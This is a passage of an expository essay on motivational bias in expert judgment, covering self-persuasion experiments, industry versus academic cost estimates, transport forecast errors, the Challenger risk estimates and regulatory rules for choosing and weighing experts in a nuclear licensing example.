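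Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated this experiment in a computer laboratory. As in the original, pairs who knew their roles before reading settled less often, but the effect was substantially smaller. A Bayesian analysis of the old and new results together gave most of the credibility to a model with no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still consider the replication a success because its results point in the same direction as the original's. The effects on predictions and fairness judgments were together about half their original size. The effect on predictions of the award, which is the factual question, shrank more, from 0.93 to 0.39 standard deviations, while the effect on judgments of a fair settlement fell from 1.09 to 0.65.

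In earlier work, Babcock and colleagues told some participants about the bias, but this changed neither their predictions nor how often they settled. These participants expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think that they themselves were immune.

Most participants in these experiments were students, while a regulator mostly deals with professionals. Stark and Milyavsky assigned 468 law students from twelve American schools to represent one party in a simulated injury case. They cite earlier research in which both lawyers and law students were overconfident on average and judged fairness in their client's favor. Babcock and colleagues write more cautiously that experienced trial attorneys "may suffer" from the bias too. They doubt that practice removes it, since an attorney who keeps getting worse verdicts than she expected can blame the judges.

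### How large the effect is

Schwardmann and colleagues compared their results with seven laboratory studies in which people had a reason to persuade or bargain. The average effect was 0.87 standard deviations in the laboratory and 0.18 among the debaters, or about 21% as large. The debaters' average covers all three measures, including charity donations, where the effect was close to zero. For factual beliefs alone, the effect among debaters was 0.26 standard deviations, about 30% of the laboratory average.

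They offer two reasons for the difference. Journals are more likely to publish large effects, which inflates the laboratory average, and laboratory researchers may choose cases that leave plenty of room for self-persuasion. The halved effect in the replication is consistent with both explanations. The laboratory average also mixes factual predictions with value judgments. In Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, for example, people playing a union or its employer judged what wage would be fair, a question with no correct answer that anyone could check. Their judgments favored their own side, and larger biases went with longer strikes.

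Suppose that arguing for the plant in the licensing case lowers the engineer's credence by 3.6 points, the average shift among debaters. Her credence falls from 0.14 to 0.104, and the regulator still narrowly refuses the license. The replicated litigation effect of 0.39 standard deviations would be large enough to change the decision. If answers are as spread out as the debaters' (a standard deviation of about 29 points), that effect is a gap of about 11 points between the sides, or nearly 6 points per person, which would lower her credence to about 0.08.

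Both calculations assume that having a side shifts a probability by as many points at 14% as at 50%, where most of the debaters' averages lay. That may well be wrong. If having a side instead changes the odds by a constant factor, the debaters' effect takes 0.14 to about 0.12 and the litigants' effect takes it to about 0.115, and the regulator refuses the license in both cases. The experiments do not settle which assumption is better. Also, no participant defended one position for a year, as the engineer has.

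### One-sided preparation

Self-persuasion has two common explanations, and both may be true. The first is that it is a by-product of preparing. A debater who spends 15 minutes looking for reasons to regret free movement ends up knowing more reasons to regret it than to welcome it. When someone then asks her about a survey, she relies on the reasons she knows without allowing for her one-sided search. Before the debate, the debaters had thought of almost one more argument, on average, for their own side than for the other.

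Schwardmann and colleagues estimated how much of the side gap came from this imbalance. They first measured how much drawing a side changed the share of arguments a debater had for the proposition. Then they measured how much that share predicted her answers among debaters on the same side. Multiplying the two gives the part of the gap that runs through the arguments:

| Measure | Total gap (points) | Part explained by the share of arguments |
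|---|---|---|
| Facts | 7.2 | 1.0 (14%) |
| Confidence in the side | 5.9 | 2.6 (44%) |

The estimate for facts has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the true figure could be zero. The method also relies on the strong assumption that nothing else affects both the arguments a debater finds and her beliefs. A debater who already believes the convenient facts may think of arguments for her side more easily.

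Counting arguments may be too crude a measure, because people can also give the same arguments different weights. In the replication by Hippel and Hoeppner, participants who knew their role in advance weighed the legal arguments in their own favor, and this accounted for the whole effect that knowing the role had on settlements. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) likewise attributes the bias to selective evaluation of information. This would explain why it mattered whether litigants learned their role before or after reading the case file, since those who had already read it as neutrals had less left to interpret.

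Schwardmann and colleagues' survey of the laboratory work includes a similar experiment on financial advice. Gneezy and coauthors had 900 online workers assess an investment either before or after learning that they would earn a commission on it. The share who believed the client would prefer that investment differed by 34 percentage points between the two groups, though the workers were not paid for accurate beliefs.

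### Believing in order to convince

The second explanation is that arguers benefit from convincing themselves. Von Hippel and Trivers argue that people who say things they do not believe may reveal this through nervousness, and that people who believe their own case avoid this risk.

Schwardmann and van der Weele tested this in a laboratory experiment, described in *Persuasion and self persuasion* (2020) on the blog Imperfect Cognitions. Participants took an intellectual test and bet money on their own performance. Those who knew they could earn money by persuading others they had done well became 6 percentage points more confident. The researchers also changed some participants' confidence separately and found that more confident people were more persuasive, both in what they said and in how they came across. Participants had no case file to read selectively, although they could still have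 remembered the test selectively.

The debating tournaments provide a weaker test. Adjudicators gave slightly higher scores to debaters whose beliefs before the draw happened to favor the side they were then assigned, but the difference was only marginally significant (*p* < 0.10). Schwardmann and colleagues call this result indicative and say it needs confirmation. It suggests that believing one's case helps, but because these beliefs came before the draw, it leaves open whether persuading oneself during preparation helps as much. These debaters might also have known more about their side.

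The results for successful debaters fit this explanation poorly. If believing convenient facts helped people win debates, the most successful debaters should show the largest gap on facts, but theirs was less than half that of the others. They were still at least as biased in their confidence in their side. Perhaps an audience responds to a speaker's conviction that her case is strong but cannot tell what she believes about a survey.

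If self-persuasion depends on giveaway signs, it should be weaker where the audience sees only text, as it often does when a language model argues. Solda and coauthors ran a version of the test-score experiment in which participants persuaded others in writing, and found an effect of 0.11 standard deviations, compared with 0.31 in the spoken version. The two experiments differed in other ways, including where the participants came from, so the comparison is only suggestive. One-sided preparation needs no audience, so it could bias an engineer who spends a month alone writing the safety case and never meets the regulator.

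## Experts, sponsors and stakeholders in real decisions

Outside the laboratory, nobody assigns engineers to sponsors at random. If a sponsor's engineers give a leak a lower probability than university engineers do, the difference could come from what the sponsor's engineers stand to gain, what they know about valves, or the beliefs that drew them to the job.

In a 2015 article, Montibeller and von Winterfeldt describe motivational biases as pervasive in decision and risk analysis but call the evidence for shading toward a preferred option "only anecdotal." Both can be true if analysts often see the bias in their own work but few people measure it. Some of it would be hard to measure. Montibeller (2018), in *Behavioral Challenges in Policy Analysis with Conflicting Objectives*, describes policy makers adding an objective because it favors a "pet" option, which biases the result without changing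 any probability.

There is better evidence than anecdote, although the people who collected it were mostly studying something else.

### Foresight panels

Governments forecast new technologies with Delphis, surveys in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Tichy (2002), in *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight*, analyzed national Delphis from Germany (1993) and Austria (1998). Panelists rated their own expertise, and those who claimed more knowledge were more optimistic. Among those who gave themselves the top rating, experts who worked in business were more optimistic than those in universities or public administration, especially about whether an innovation would be realized and who could lead in exploiting it.

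Tichy attributes the optimism to insiders being too involved and underestimating how hard it is to bring a technology into use. That would be wishful thinking or self-persuasion, not misreporting. But the optimism could also have other sources, since people in business may have seen unpublished prototypes, and people who expect a technology to succeed are more likely to work on it. Private knowledge is the weaker of these two alternatives, because the optimism was most pronounced for the least pioneering innovations, where insiders should have the least private knowledge.

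Ecken, Gnatzy and von der Gracht (2011), in *Desirability bias in foresight*, studied bias from panelists' own wishes rather than from their employers. Across six Delphi studies, panelists gave higher probabilities to desirable developments than to neutral ones, and lower probabilities to undesirable ones. The bias shrank over the rounds but did not always disappear.

The panelists' wishes were not randomly assigned either, so panelists, like Roosevelt's voters, may have come to favor developments they already expected. They may also have been right to rate desirable technologies as more likely than neutral ones, since people put money and effort into what they want. The shrinking of the bias is ambiguous too. Seeing the group's answers pulls each panelist toward the average, which removes the effect of one panelist's wish but not of a wish the whole panel shares, a problem Ecken and colleagues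 warn about.

Cuhls, Dragomir and colleagues (2022), in *Probability and desirability of future developments*, found no such pattern in a later Delphi, a large survey that helped to prepare the European Union's research program Horizon Europe. Participants estimated when each development would happen and voted for arguments about it. Developments with more votes for their desirability did not receive earlier dates. This is weak evidence against a bias in any one panelist, because the study compared developments rather than people who wanted different things, and participants gave dates rather than probabilities.

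### Energy costs compared by employer

If a stake in an industry makes people optimistic about it, nuclear companies' experts should expect cheaper reactors than academics do. Díaz Anadón, Nemet and Verdolini (2013), in *The future costs of nuclear power using multiple expert elicitations*, found the opposite. They pooled three elicitations in which 67 American and European experts estimated what it would cost to build a reactor in 2030, leaving out interest during construction. Experts in industry gave median estimates about 32% higher than academics did, and experts in public institutions about 14% higher. (The regression is in logarithms, and an exact conversion gives roughly 37% and 15%.)

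Díaz Anadón and colleagues suggest that industry experts think more about rising costs for labor, materials and licensing, which academics can overlook. If so, this knowledge affected the industry experts' estimates more than any bias from the industry's interest did.

That interest could favor either high or low estimates, though. A company that wants orders gains from a low estimate, while one that wants a subsidy, or fears blame for an overrun, gains from a high one. Academics also have a stake, because they might receive some of the public money spent on research, and it is easier to argue for funding a technology that looks promising than one that looks expensive. Two of the three surveys asked experts what public research budget they would recommend, and the answers ranged from 1.5 to 20 times current spending. Nothing in the data shows that this stake affected academics' estimates,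 but they are a poor stand-in for experts with no stake.

The pattern did not carry over to solar power. Verdolini, Diaz Anadon and colleagues, in *The effects of expert selection, elicitation design, and R&D assumptions*, standardized five elicitations of the cost of solar electricity in 2030:

| Comparison of median cost estimates | Nuclear | Solar |
|---|---|---|
| Industry against academics | 32% higher | No detectable difference |
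| Public institutions against academics | 14% higher | No detectable difference |
| US experts against European experts | 22% lower | No detectable difference |
| Interviews in person against online surveys | No detectable difference | About 60% lower |

Verdolini and colleagues suggest that people in both industries relied on what they had recently seen, a cognitive bias called availability. Between 2007 and 2011, nuclear companies saw delays and rising costs, and solar companies saw falling prices.

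The difference in statistical methods may also matter. The main nuclear analysis treated 393 estimates as independent, although each expert gave about six on average. One pessimistic engineer can therefore count several times, which makes a difference between employers look more certain than it is. The solar analysis allowed for repeated answers from the same person, but its main models included only 39 experts, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The large gap between interviews and online surveys could instead reflect where the studies were published, since the interview studies were the ones that appeared in peer-reviewed journals.

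Toxicologists fit the expected pattern better. Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic (1992), in *Intuitive Toxicology*, surveyed members of the American professional society and found that those working in industry considered chemicals safer than those in universities and government did. Respondents mostly rated their agreement with general statements about chemicals and risk, so their answers mix beliefs about harm with attitudes toward it. People who already think chemicals are mostly safe may also be more willing to work for a company that makes them.

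These comparisons don't give analysts a general correction for an industry expert's estimate. In the licensing case, the nuclear result would suggest that the sponsor's engineer overstates problems, while Tichy's would suggest that she understates them.

### Forecasts for public works

Forecasts for roads and railways, unlike the judgments of expert panels, can be compared with what happened. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared the estimated cost at the time of the decision to build with the final cost, adjusted for inflation, for 258 transport projects worth about $90 billion. Almost nine in ten cost more than estimated, and the average overrun was 28%. In 2005 the same researchers compared forecast and actual traffic for 210 projects.

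| Type of project | Projects with cost data | Average cost overrun | Actual traffic against forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 58 | 44.7% | 51.4% lower |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33 | 33.8% | – |
| Roads | 167 | 20.4% | 9.5% higher |

The two errors compound for rail. If a line's benefits are proportional to its passengers, a line with both average errors has about a third of its forecast benefit-cost ratio (0.486/1.447). A forecast ratio of 1.5 would become about 0.5. *From Nobel Prize to project management* also says that benefit-cost ratios are often wrong by several factors, especially for rail.

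### Deception, optimism or selection

Flyvbjerg and his coauthors attribute most of the cost underestimation to deception. They argue that honest technical errors should fall on both sides of the true cost and shrink as methods improve, but the estimates were almost always too low and the errors had not shrunk in 70 years. Sincere optimism should also fade, since professionals can learn from earlier overruns. But promoters who compete for public money always have a reason to state a low cost.

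The most direct evidence of deception comes from interviews that Martin Wachs, an American planning scholar, held with people who had worked on transit forecasts. Planners, engineers and economists told him that they had revised their forecasts repeatedly because the figures did not satisfy their superiors, who needed numbers good enough to win federal funding. This is misreporting in the strict sense, because the forecasters knew what their first answer had been. Wachs did not sample projects at random, so his interviews show that the practice exists but not how common it is.

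The argument that professionals would have learned to correct their optimism is less convincing. Football fans stayed optimistic through four months of weekly results, while a rail forecaster may wait ten years for one result, and may have changed jobs by then. Forecasters could therefore stay too optimistic for decades without lying, much as programmers do about their own schedules.

Other critics dispute how cost growth is measured. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui argued in 2018 that much of it comes from changes to a project after the decision to build, so the early estimate and the final cost describe two different projects. Flyvbjerg's side replies that decision makers relied on the early estimate, and that a forecaster should expect the usual changes. Both points are reasonable. Leaving out predictable changes makes a forecast bad, but it doesn't prove an intention to mislead.

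Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, object that overruns can appear even if every forecast is unbiased. A ministry tends to build the projects that look cheap, and some of these look cheap only because their costs happened to be underestimated. Those projects will overrun, while projects whose costs were overestimated never get built, so nobody discovers the error.

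The size of this effect can be worked out for a simple case. Suppose many equally useful projects have true costs that average 100, with a standard deviation of 20. Each estimate equals the true cost plus an honest error that averages zero and also has a standard deviation of 20, and both follow a normal distribution. Half of the variation in the estimates is then error, so a project whose estimate is 40 below average will, on average, turn out to cost only 20 below average. If the ministry builds the projects with the lowest estimates, the results are:

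| Share of projects built | Average estimate | Average true cost | Overrun | Built projects that overrun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 100 | 0% | 50% |
| Cheapest-looking half | 77 | 89 | 15% | 75% |
| Cheapest-looking fifth | 60 | 80 | 33% | 90% |
| Cheapest-looking tenth | 50 | 75 | 49% | 95% |

A ministry that uses cost estimates to choose one project in five would see roughly the pattern that Flyvbjerg and his coauthors found, with nine in ten projects over budget and an average overrun of about 30%, even if nobody had lied or been optimistic. Honest errors therefore need not average out among the projects that get built. This doesn't show that selection caused the real overruns, because ministries also choose projects for political reasons, and selection has a smaller effect when the decision depends less on the estimate.

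Selection also does not easily explain road traffic. If a ministry picks roads because their traffic forecasts are high, traffic should tend to fall short of the forecasts, just as costs tend to exceed theirs. But the roads carried 9.5% more traffic than forecast on average. Deception by promoters has the same problem, since a promoter would inflate the traffic forecast. Defenders of the deception explanation can answer that rail projects face harder competition for money, which would explain why rail forecasts are the most optimistic. New roads may also attract traffic that the forecasting models leave out.

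A better test would compare the errors in projects that were close to rejection with those in projects that faced no competition, or use an outside team's cost estimates for rejected projects. The records show that the forecasts behind approved projects are too favorable, and the interviews show that some forecasters made them so on purpose. Without data from such a test, it is unclear how much of the 28% each cause accounts for. A ministry can still correct a new forecast by comparing it with similar past projects, because this works whichever cause produced the error.

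### The shuttle estimates

The space shuttle Challenger broke up shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the accident. In an appendix to its report, he compared estimates of the probability of losing a shuttle on a flight, which ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers at NASA, the US space agency. Feynman pointed out that at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

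Feynman also reported estimates for a failure of the shuttle's main engines:

| Source of the estimate | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| NASA's engineers at the Marshall center | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

This is the order we would expect if stakes distort probabilities. The consultant had the least to lose, the manufacturer's engineers gave a figure about 30 times lower than NASA's engineers, and the managers had to defend the program to Congress. The managers and the Marshall engineers worked for the same agency, so a difference in employer can't explain their disagreement, as it might explain the toxicologists'.

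The flight record favored the engineers' estimate. The range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, about 1 in 24, and Feynman thought 1 in 50 was reasonable for mature rockets. The shuttle's 24 successful flights before the accident were only weak evidence for the managers' figure. If the probability of a loss was 1 in 100, as the engineers estimated, such a run had a 79% chance of happening. Under the managers' figure it was practically certain, so it favored their figure by a factor of only about 1.3. The loss on the 25th flight favored the engineers' figure by a factor of 1,000. By the program's end in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or 1 in 68.

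The managers' figure was therefore badly wrong, and Feynman offered two possible explanations. NASA may have wanted to assure the government of its success in order to keep its funding, which would be misreporting. Or the managers may have sincerely believed the figure, in which case they were remarkably out of touch with their own engineers. That belief could have come from self-persuasion or from not knowing what the engineers knew.

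Another possibility is that the managers' figure was a target rather than an estimate. NASA officials argued that because the shuttle carried people, the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. An organization can set a target for reliability, repeat it in its documents, and eventually treat it as a finding. This can happen even if no one wants a particular answer, although a manager who liked the answer had less reason to question it.

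The engineers' estimates also have a weakness, because Feynman collected them after the accident, when a high probability of failure was easy to believe and a low one would have made an engineer look foolish. Hindsight could explain some of the difference, but hardly a factor of a thousand, and the safety officer's count of earlier rockets did not depend on hindsight.

The size of the gap is a reason to doubt that arguing for a side fully explains it. Among the tournament debaters, being assigned a side moved beliefs by about 3.6 percentage points. Near 50%, a drop of that size multiplies the odds by 0.87, and it would take 48 such drops to get from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Years of defending a program could have a larger effect than 15 minutes of preparation, but a simpler explanation would be that the 1 in 100,000 figure was a target mistaken for an estimate.

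The managers' and engineers' estimates differed by less than one percentage point, so an analyst looking for shading of five or six points, as in the licensing case, would have missed the disagreement. For rare disasters, the ratio between two estimates matters more than the difference, because the threshold for grounding the shuttle might be 1 in 1,000.

### Overstating harm

The rival firm's engineer had a reason to overstate the probability of a leak, and an official at the regulator may have one too. Newspapers will name her if she approves a plant that leaks, but nobody will find out if she rejects one that would have run safely for 40 years. This stake pushes her estimate up even if she has no hostility toward the sponsor. The public-sector experts may have expected higher nuclear costs for this reason, or because they knew more about past overruns.

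Caution can also be official policy, as in environmental risk assessments that are deliberately "conservative". Assessors usually set each uncertain factor to a value near the top of its plausible range.

Suppose a risk is the product of three independent factors, such as the amount released, the share that reaches people, and the harm per unit. Each factor follows a lognormal distribution (its logarithm is normal), with a 95th percentile five times its median. A cautious assessor who uses the 95th percentile of all three gets 5 × 5 × 5, or 125 times the median risk. The 95th percentile of the product is only about 16 times the median, because all three factors are rarely high at once. An expected-value calculation needs the average risk, which is about 4.2 times the median, so the cautious figure is about 30 times too high.

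In the licensing case, a plant with a true leak probability of 0.004 would receive a figure of about 0.12, which is above the threshold of 0.10. The regulator would therefore refuse to license a plant worth +9.6 to the public. When the sponsor's engineer shaded the probability, the public lost only 4.

Nichols and Zeckhauser objected to this practice in *The Perils of Prudence* (1986), partly because it can distort priorities. Conservative assumptions inflate a risk most where knowledge is poorest, so a regulator comparing two hazards using cautious estimates may spend money on the less understood one even though the other kills more people.

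When a published rule calls for cautious estimates, the regulator knows which way the figure is biased and roughly why, and can ask for the average instead. But if an expert shades an estimate by privately adding a margin of safety, nobody can subtract it, and a second cautious expert further along may add another.

A regulator can also be cautious without changing any probability. If it values a leak at −190 instead of −90, the expected value of licensing becomes 10 − 200*p* and the threshold falls from 0.10 to 0.05. The sponsor can then dispute the −190 in public, and the engineer can still give their best estimate of the probability of a leak.

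## Choosing whom to ask and what to tell them

Before anyone states a probability, the regulator has to decide whom to ask. It can turn away the sponsor's engineer, ask her and disclose her stake, ask an opponent of the plant as well, or get an estimate from an expert who doesn't know which side will use it.

### What exclusion costs

Excluding everyone with a stake in the decision removes the motive to shade probabilities, and outsiders can check that the regulator has done this, because employment records are easier to inspect than beliefs. But the exclusion also removes people with relevant knowledge, such as the sponsor's engineer, who knows the valves because the sponsor pays her to maintain them.

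Suppose the regulator can ask either the sponsor's engineer or an outside engineer who has no stake but has never worked on this design. The outside engineer is equally likely to state half or twice the right figure. The sponsor's engineer knows the right figure but shifts it six points in the sponsor's favor. The public's loss is the expected value it gives up when the regulator makes the wrong decision.

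| Right figure | Sponsor's engineer states | Public's loss | Outsider states | Public's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 (license) | 0.01 | 0 | 0.035 or 0.14 | 1.5 |
| 0.14 (refuse) | 0.08 | 4 | 0.07 or 0.28 | 2 |
| 0.18 (refuse) | 0.12 | 0 | 0.09 or 0.36 | 4 |

If the three cases are equally likely, the public loses 1.3 on average by relying on the biased insider and 2.5 by relying on the ignorant outsider. But an insider who knows the threshold could state 0.09 in both of the cases that call for a refusal, which would raise the average loss from relying on her to 4. Excluding insiders is better when outsiders know nearly as much as they do, or when nothing limits how far insiders can shade their probabilities.

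Excluding people because of their employer also misses some who have a stake. According to guidance from PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, motivational bias can arise when an expert has taken a strong stand in the past and does not want to contradict it. A professor who has campaigned against reactors for 20 years may have no financial interest to declare.

### What official guidance requires

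In its *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (November 2024), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) advises against eliciting judgments from employees of license holders or applicants, or from people who receive substantive support from them, unless their knowledge is unique in the technical community. The sponsor's engineer could take part only under that exception. The NRC also wants the panel to be an adequate sample of the technical community, which is hard to arrange in a field where most specialists work for the industry.

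The guidance also divides the work among several roles. Resource experts present data and explain its limits, but make no judgments. Proponent experts make the judgments and defend them against challenges, and technical integrators combine the results. The rules on conflicts of interest apply to every role "to the extent practical". If a regulator needs the sponsor's engineer, it could make her a resource expert and get her maintenance records without asking for her probability. She could still choose which records to bring, which is one reason for the integrators to challenge the data too.

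A small trial of the draft guidance did include industry experts. Coles, Baweja and Jefferson (2024), in *Use of Expert Elicitation Guidance to Inform a Small-Scale Knowledge Judgment Application*, describe a workshop on estimating how long plant operators need to respond to an event. Four of the experts were from the NRC and two from industry, and two more industry experts contributed by email. The organizers asked for experience and good practice rather than numbers, so the experts gave no probabilities that could be biased.

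Older NRC guidance relies less on exclusion. Kotra, Lee and colleagues (1996) wrote *Branch Technical Position on the Use of Expert Elicitation* for the planned nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. They did not want to lose crucial information because a knowledgeable person had a potential conflict. Some of the subjects had few experts, and most of those had probably already worked with an interested party. They recommend that each expert state any conflicts in writing, for the record, and that the panel include other members who offset a conflicted expert's influence. Those members should see both the conflicted expert's reasoning and the nature of the conflict.

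Kotra and colleagues also write that careful selection and warnings can generally reduce motivational bias, and that cognitive biases are harder to reduce. This seems to contradict Montibeller and von Winterfeldt, who consider all motivational biases hard to correct. The two sources can agree about selection, since asking someone other than the engineer avoids the engineer's bias without correcting it. The claim about warnings is more doubtful, since a warning made no difference to the mock litigants.

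The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the European Union's institutions, deals with interests mainly through general rules for its scientific experts. EFSA's *Guidance on expert knowledge elicitation in food and feed safety risk assessment* (2014) treats selecting experts as part of the preparation and identifies who is responsible for each phase. EFSA's *Trusted science* explains that experts declare their interests and staff then assess whether any of them is a conflict. The current rules, which EFSA (2025) adopted in March and corrected in November, place unconditional restrictions on people employed by the food industry and on financial investments. Under the 2018 rules that they replaced, EFSA applied a two-year cooling-off period to former employees of food companies and of lobbying organizations, including campaign groups.

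Screening experts for conflicts of interest still takes judgment. The statistician Tony O'Hagan, who helped develop the SHELF elicitation method, once declared a short consultancy for a British workforce planning body. EFSA decided the consultancy was not a conflict for the meeting in question.

In SHELF, the analyst first fills in a form with the experts' names, fields and conflicts of interest (O'Hagan 2019, *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*). A second form records the discussion and the judgments without attributing them to individuals. A reader can therefore learn that one of five experts works for the sponsor, but not which estimate is hers. The NRC, by contrast, wants experts who are willing to be identified publicly with their judgments.

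Naming engineers and keeping them anonymous both have advantages. If an engineer's name is next to her number, other specialists can hold her accountable for it, but so can her employer. Anonymity protects an engineer who wants to state 0.14 against her firm's wishes. It also protects one who states 0.08 to please the firm from other specialists' criticism, and she can still please the firm by telling her manager which number is hers.

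### Disclosure

If the engineer discloses her stake, the regulator can use her knowledge and allow for that stake. This works only if she doesn't bias her estimate further after disclosing, and the regulator discounts it by about the right amount.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested both conditions in an experiment published in 2005. Participants estimated the value of a jar of coins they saw only briefly and from a distance, and earned more for being accurate. Each had an adviser who had examined the jar closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others when it was high. Advisers paid for high estimates suggested higher values, and higher still when the estimator knew how they were paid. The estimators discounted the disclosed advice, but not by enough to cancel the extra exaggeration, so on average disclosure left them worse off.

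The researchers suggest two reasons for the extra exaggeration. Advisers may feel that a warning gives them permission to exaggerate, and they may exaggerate more because they expect listeners to discount their advice. In the licensing case, an engineer who would have stated 0.08 might state 0.03 after disclosing her contract. If the regulator then added 0.04, it would arrive at 0.07, which is further from her credence of 0.14 than the 0.08 it would have accepted without knowing about the contract.

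The coin advisers only had to give a stranger a number, whereas NRC panelists have to justify theirs to other specialists, so the result is strongest as evidence against declaration forms that nobody follows up. A form also identifies the stake without showing how far, or in which direction, it has moved the number. For example, a regulator that automatically raised the nuclear industry's cost estimates to correct for the industry's stake would have widened the gap between them and the academics' lower estimates.

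### Hiding the side

An expert who doesn't know which side wants her opinion cannot lean toward it. The legal scholar Christopher Robertson proposed blinding experts in court cases by having the litigant go through an intermediary, who selects an expert and pays for an opinion without naming the client. Robertson and David Yokum then showed mock jurors a staged malpractice trial. Having a blinded expert roughly doubled a side's odds of a favorable verdict. This is evidence that jurors trust blinded experts more, but the experiment did not test whether blinding makes their opinions more accurate.

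The mock lawsuits are better evidence on that. The two parties' predictions were closer together when they read the file before learning their roles, though the effect was smaller in the replication. An analyst can use the same order with an outside engineer by giving him the inspection records and taking his estimate before telling him who commissioned it.

Nobody can blind the sponsor's own engineer, and an outside specialist might recognize the plant from its drawings. A sponsor could also order five blind opinions and submit only the lowest. If honest opinions are normally distributed around 0.14 with a standard deviation of 0.04, the lowest of five will average about 0.09, and the regulator will grant the license although nobody has deliberately lowered an estimate. Blinding therefore needs a rule that the sponsor must submit every opinion it ordered.

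Hiding the purpose also conflicts with standard practice. Kotra and colleagues want experts to understand, before the session, why the analyst needs their judgments and how the analysis will use them. This is sensible because an engineer who doesn't know whether a slow drip counts as a leak can't give a useful probability. An analyst can define the leak and the period precisely and still withhold the regulator's payoffs, since those would reveal the threshold. Withholding the payoffs doesn't help if they are already public.

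The experts may also learn the threshold late in the process. Under the NRC's procedure, the integrators combine the judgments, try out the result in its intended use, and discuss it with the experts before making it final. This discussion can catch mistakes, but it can also show an engineer that the combined figure is 0.11 while she still has time to change her estimate. Kotra and colleagues ask analysts to record the reason for every revision, so a reviewer can at least see who changed a number after learning how it would affect the decision.

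### Balancing opposed stakes

When everyone who knows the plant has a stake in the decision, the regulator can ask people on both sides. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt recommend using several experts with different points of view to counter all five of the motivational biases they identify. How the regulator should then use the experts' probabilities is less obvious.

The simplest answer is to average them. Suppose the sponsor's engineer and a rival firm's engineer have the same credence, and each shades toward the decision that suits her firm:

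| Shared credence | Sponsor's engineer states | Rival's engineer states | Average | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.14 | Refuse, correctly |
| 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.20 | Refuse, correctly |
| 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.13 | Refuse, wrongly |

The average equals the shared credence only when the two engineers shade their reports by equal amounts. Otherwise it is off by half the difference between the two shifts, an error of six points in the second and third rows. In the third row, the public loses a plant worth +3 because of that error.

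Among the tournament debaters, the two sides ended up about equally far from the neutral adjudicators. But those debaters got their sides by lottery and had the same reasons to persuade. A sponsor with a billion-dollar contract and a residents' group with a part-time consultant have different reasons. They may also have disagreed honestly before either had anything to argue for, in which case they never had a shared credence that averaging could recover.

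Small probabilities cause a further imbalance, because there is more room above 0.07 than below it. If both engineers have a credence of 0.14, but one halves the odds and the other doubles them, they report about 0.075 and 0.246, which average 0.16. Averaging the logarithms of the odds would give 0.14 again, but the regulator would have to know that the engineers shade their reports in this way.

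A simple average also lets opponents block the plant on their own. If the rival's engineer states 0.20 or more, the average is at least 0.10 even if the sponsor's engineer states zero.

The regulator can keep the two estimates separate instead of averaging them. Kotra and colleagues say that when experts continue to disagree widely, the analyst should report each view, so that the analysis can use them separately or as the extremes of a sensitivity analysis. A regulator that sees 0.08 and 0.32, rather than only their average of 0.20, knows that its decision depends on which engineer is right and can look for the fact they disagree about, such as how often the seals fail.

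In SHELF, the experts first write down their own judgments, then discuss them and agree on what a rational, impartial observer would conclude. This could give a good argument more weight than a large exaggeration, but that depends on which experts take part. O'Hagan advises choosing experts who will listen, and suggests that someone with very firm opinions might submit them in writing instead of attending. The engineers on both sides could easily have opinions that firm. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt also warn that a group working toward consensus can amplify its members' biases, so a panel that mostly favors the plant may favor it more after the discussion.

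### Who chooses the experts

Interested parties can also help set the values without estimating the probabilities. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt recommend consulting several stakeholders with different values when people may be favoring an option. In the licensing case, valuing a leak at −40, −90 or −190 gives a threshold of 0.20, 0.10 or 0.05. If the sponsor argues for −40, the neighbors argue for −190, and the selected experts put the probability of a leak at 0.14, the plant passes only on the sponsor's value.

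The parties can still dispute the choice of experts. While NRC staff were developing guidance for the waste program, the NRC's commissioners asked who decides that someone is an expert, and how. The question was pressing at Yucca Mountain because the Department of Energy wanted to build the repository and would also organize the elicitations. Critics had accused it of relying almost entirely on its own scientists and contractors. Kotra and colleagues did not bar the department from using its own people, but they recommended that it take outside nominations, for example from professional societies and public interest groups, and choose among the nominees by explicit, documented criteria. The same standards of impartiality should apply to the people who run the interviews, since they can also influence the answers.

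EFSA has faced the same dispute. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Recruitment errors* (2017) reports the campaign group's own 2013 count, which found that almost 60 percent of the agency's experts had direct or indirect financial interests in companies whose products the agency was assessing. The total depends on what counts as an indirect interest, and it does not show that any expert's judgment was wrong. But with a count that high, a critic can challenge a panel without disputing any of its estimates.

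The choice of panel can decide the case even when everyone shades their estimate by the same amount. Suppose the correct probability is 0.12, which is high enough that the regulator should refuse the license. Engineers who favor the plant state 0.06, and those who oppose it state 0.18. A panel with one of each averages 0.12, and the regulator refuses. A panel of three supporters and one opponent averages 0.09, and the plant gets its license.

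## Running the interview so that a preference shows

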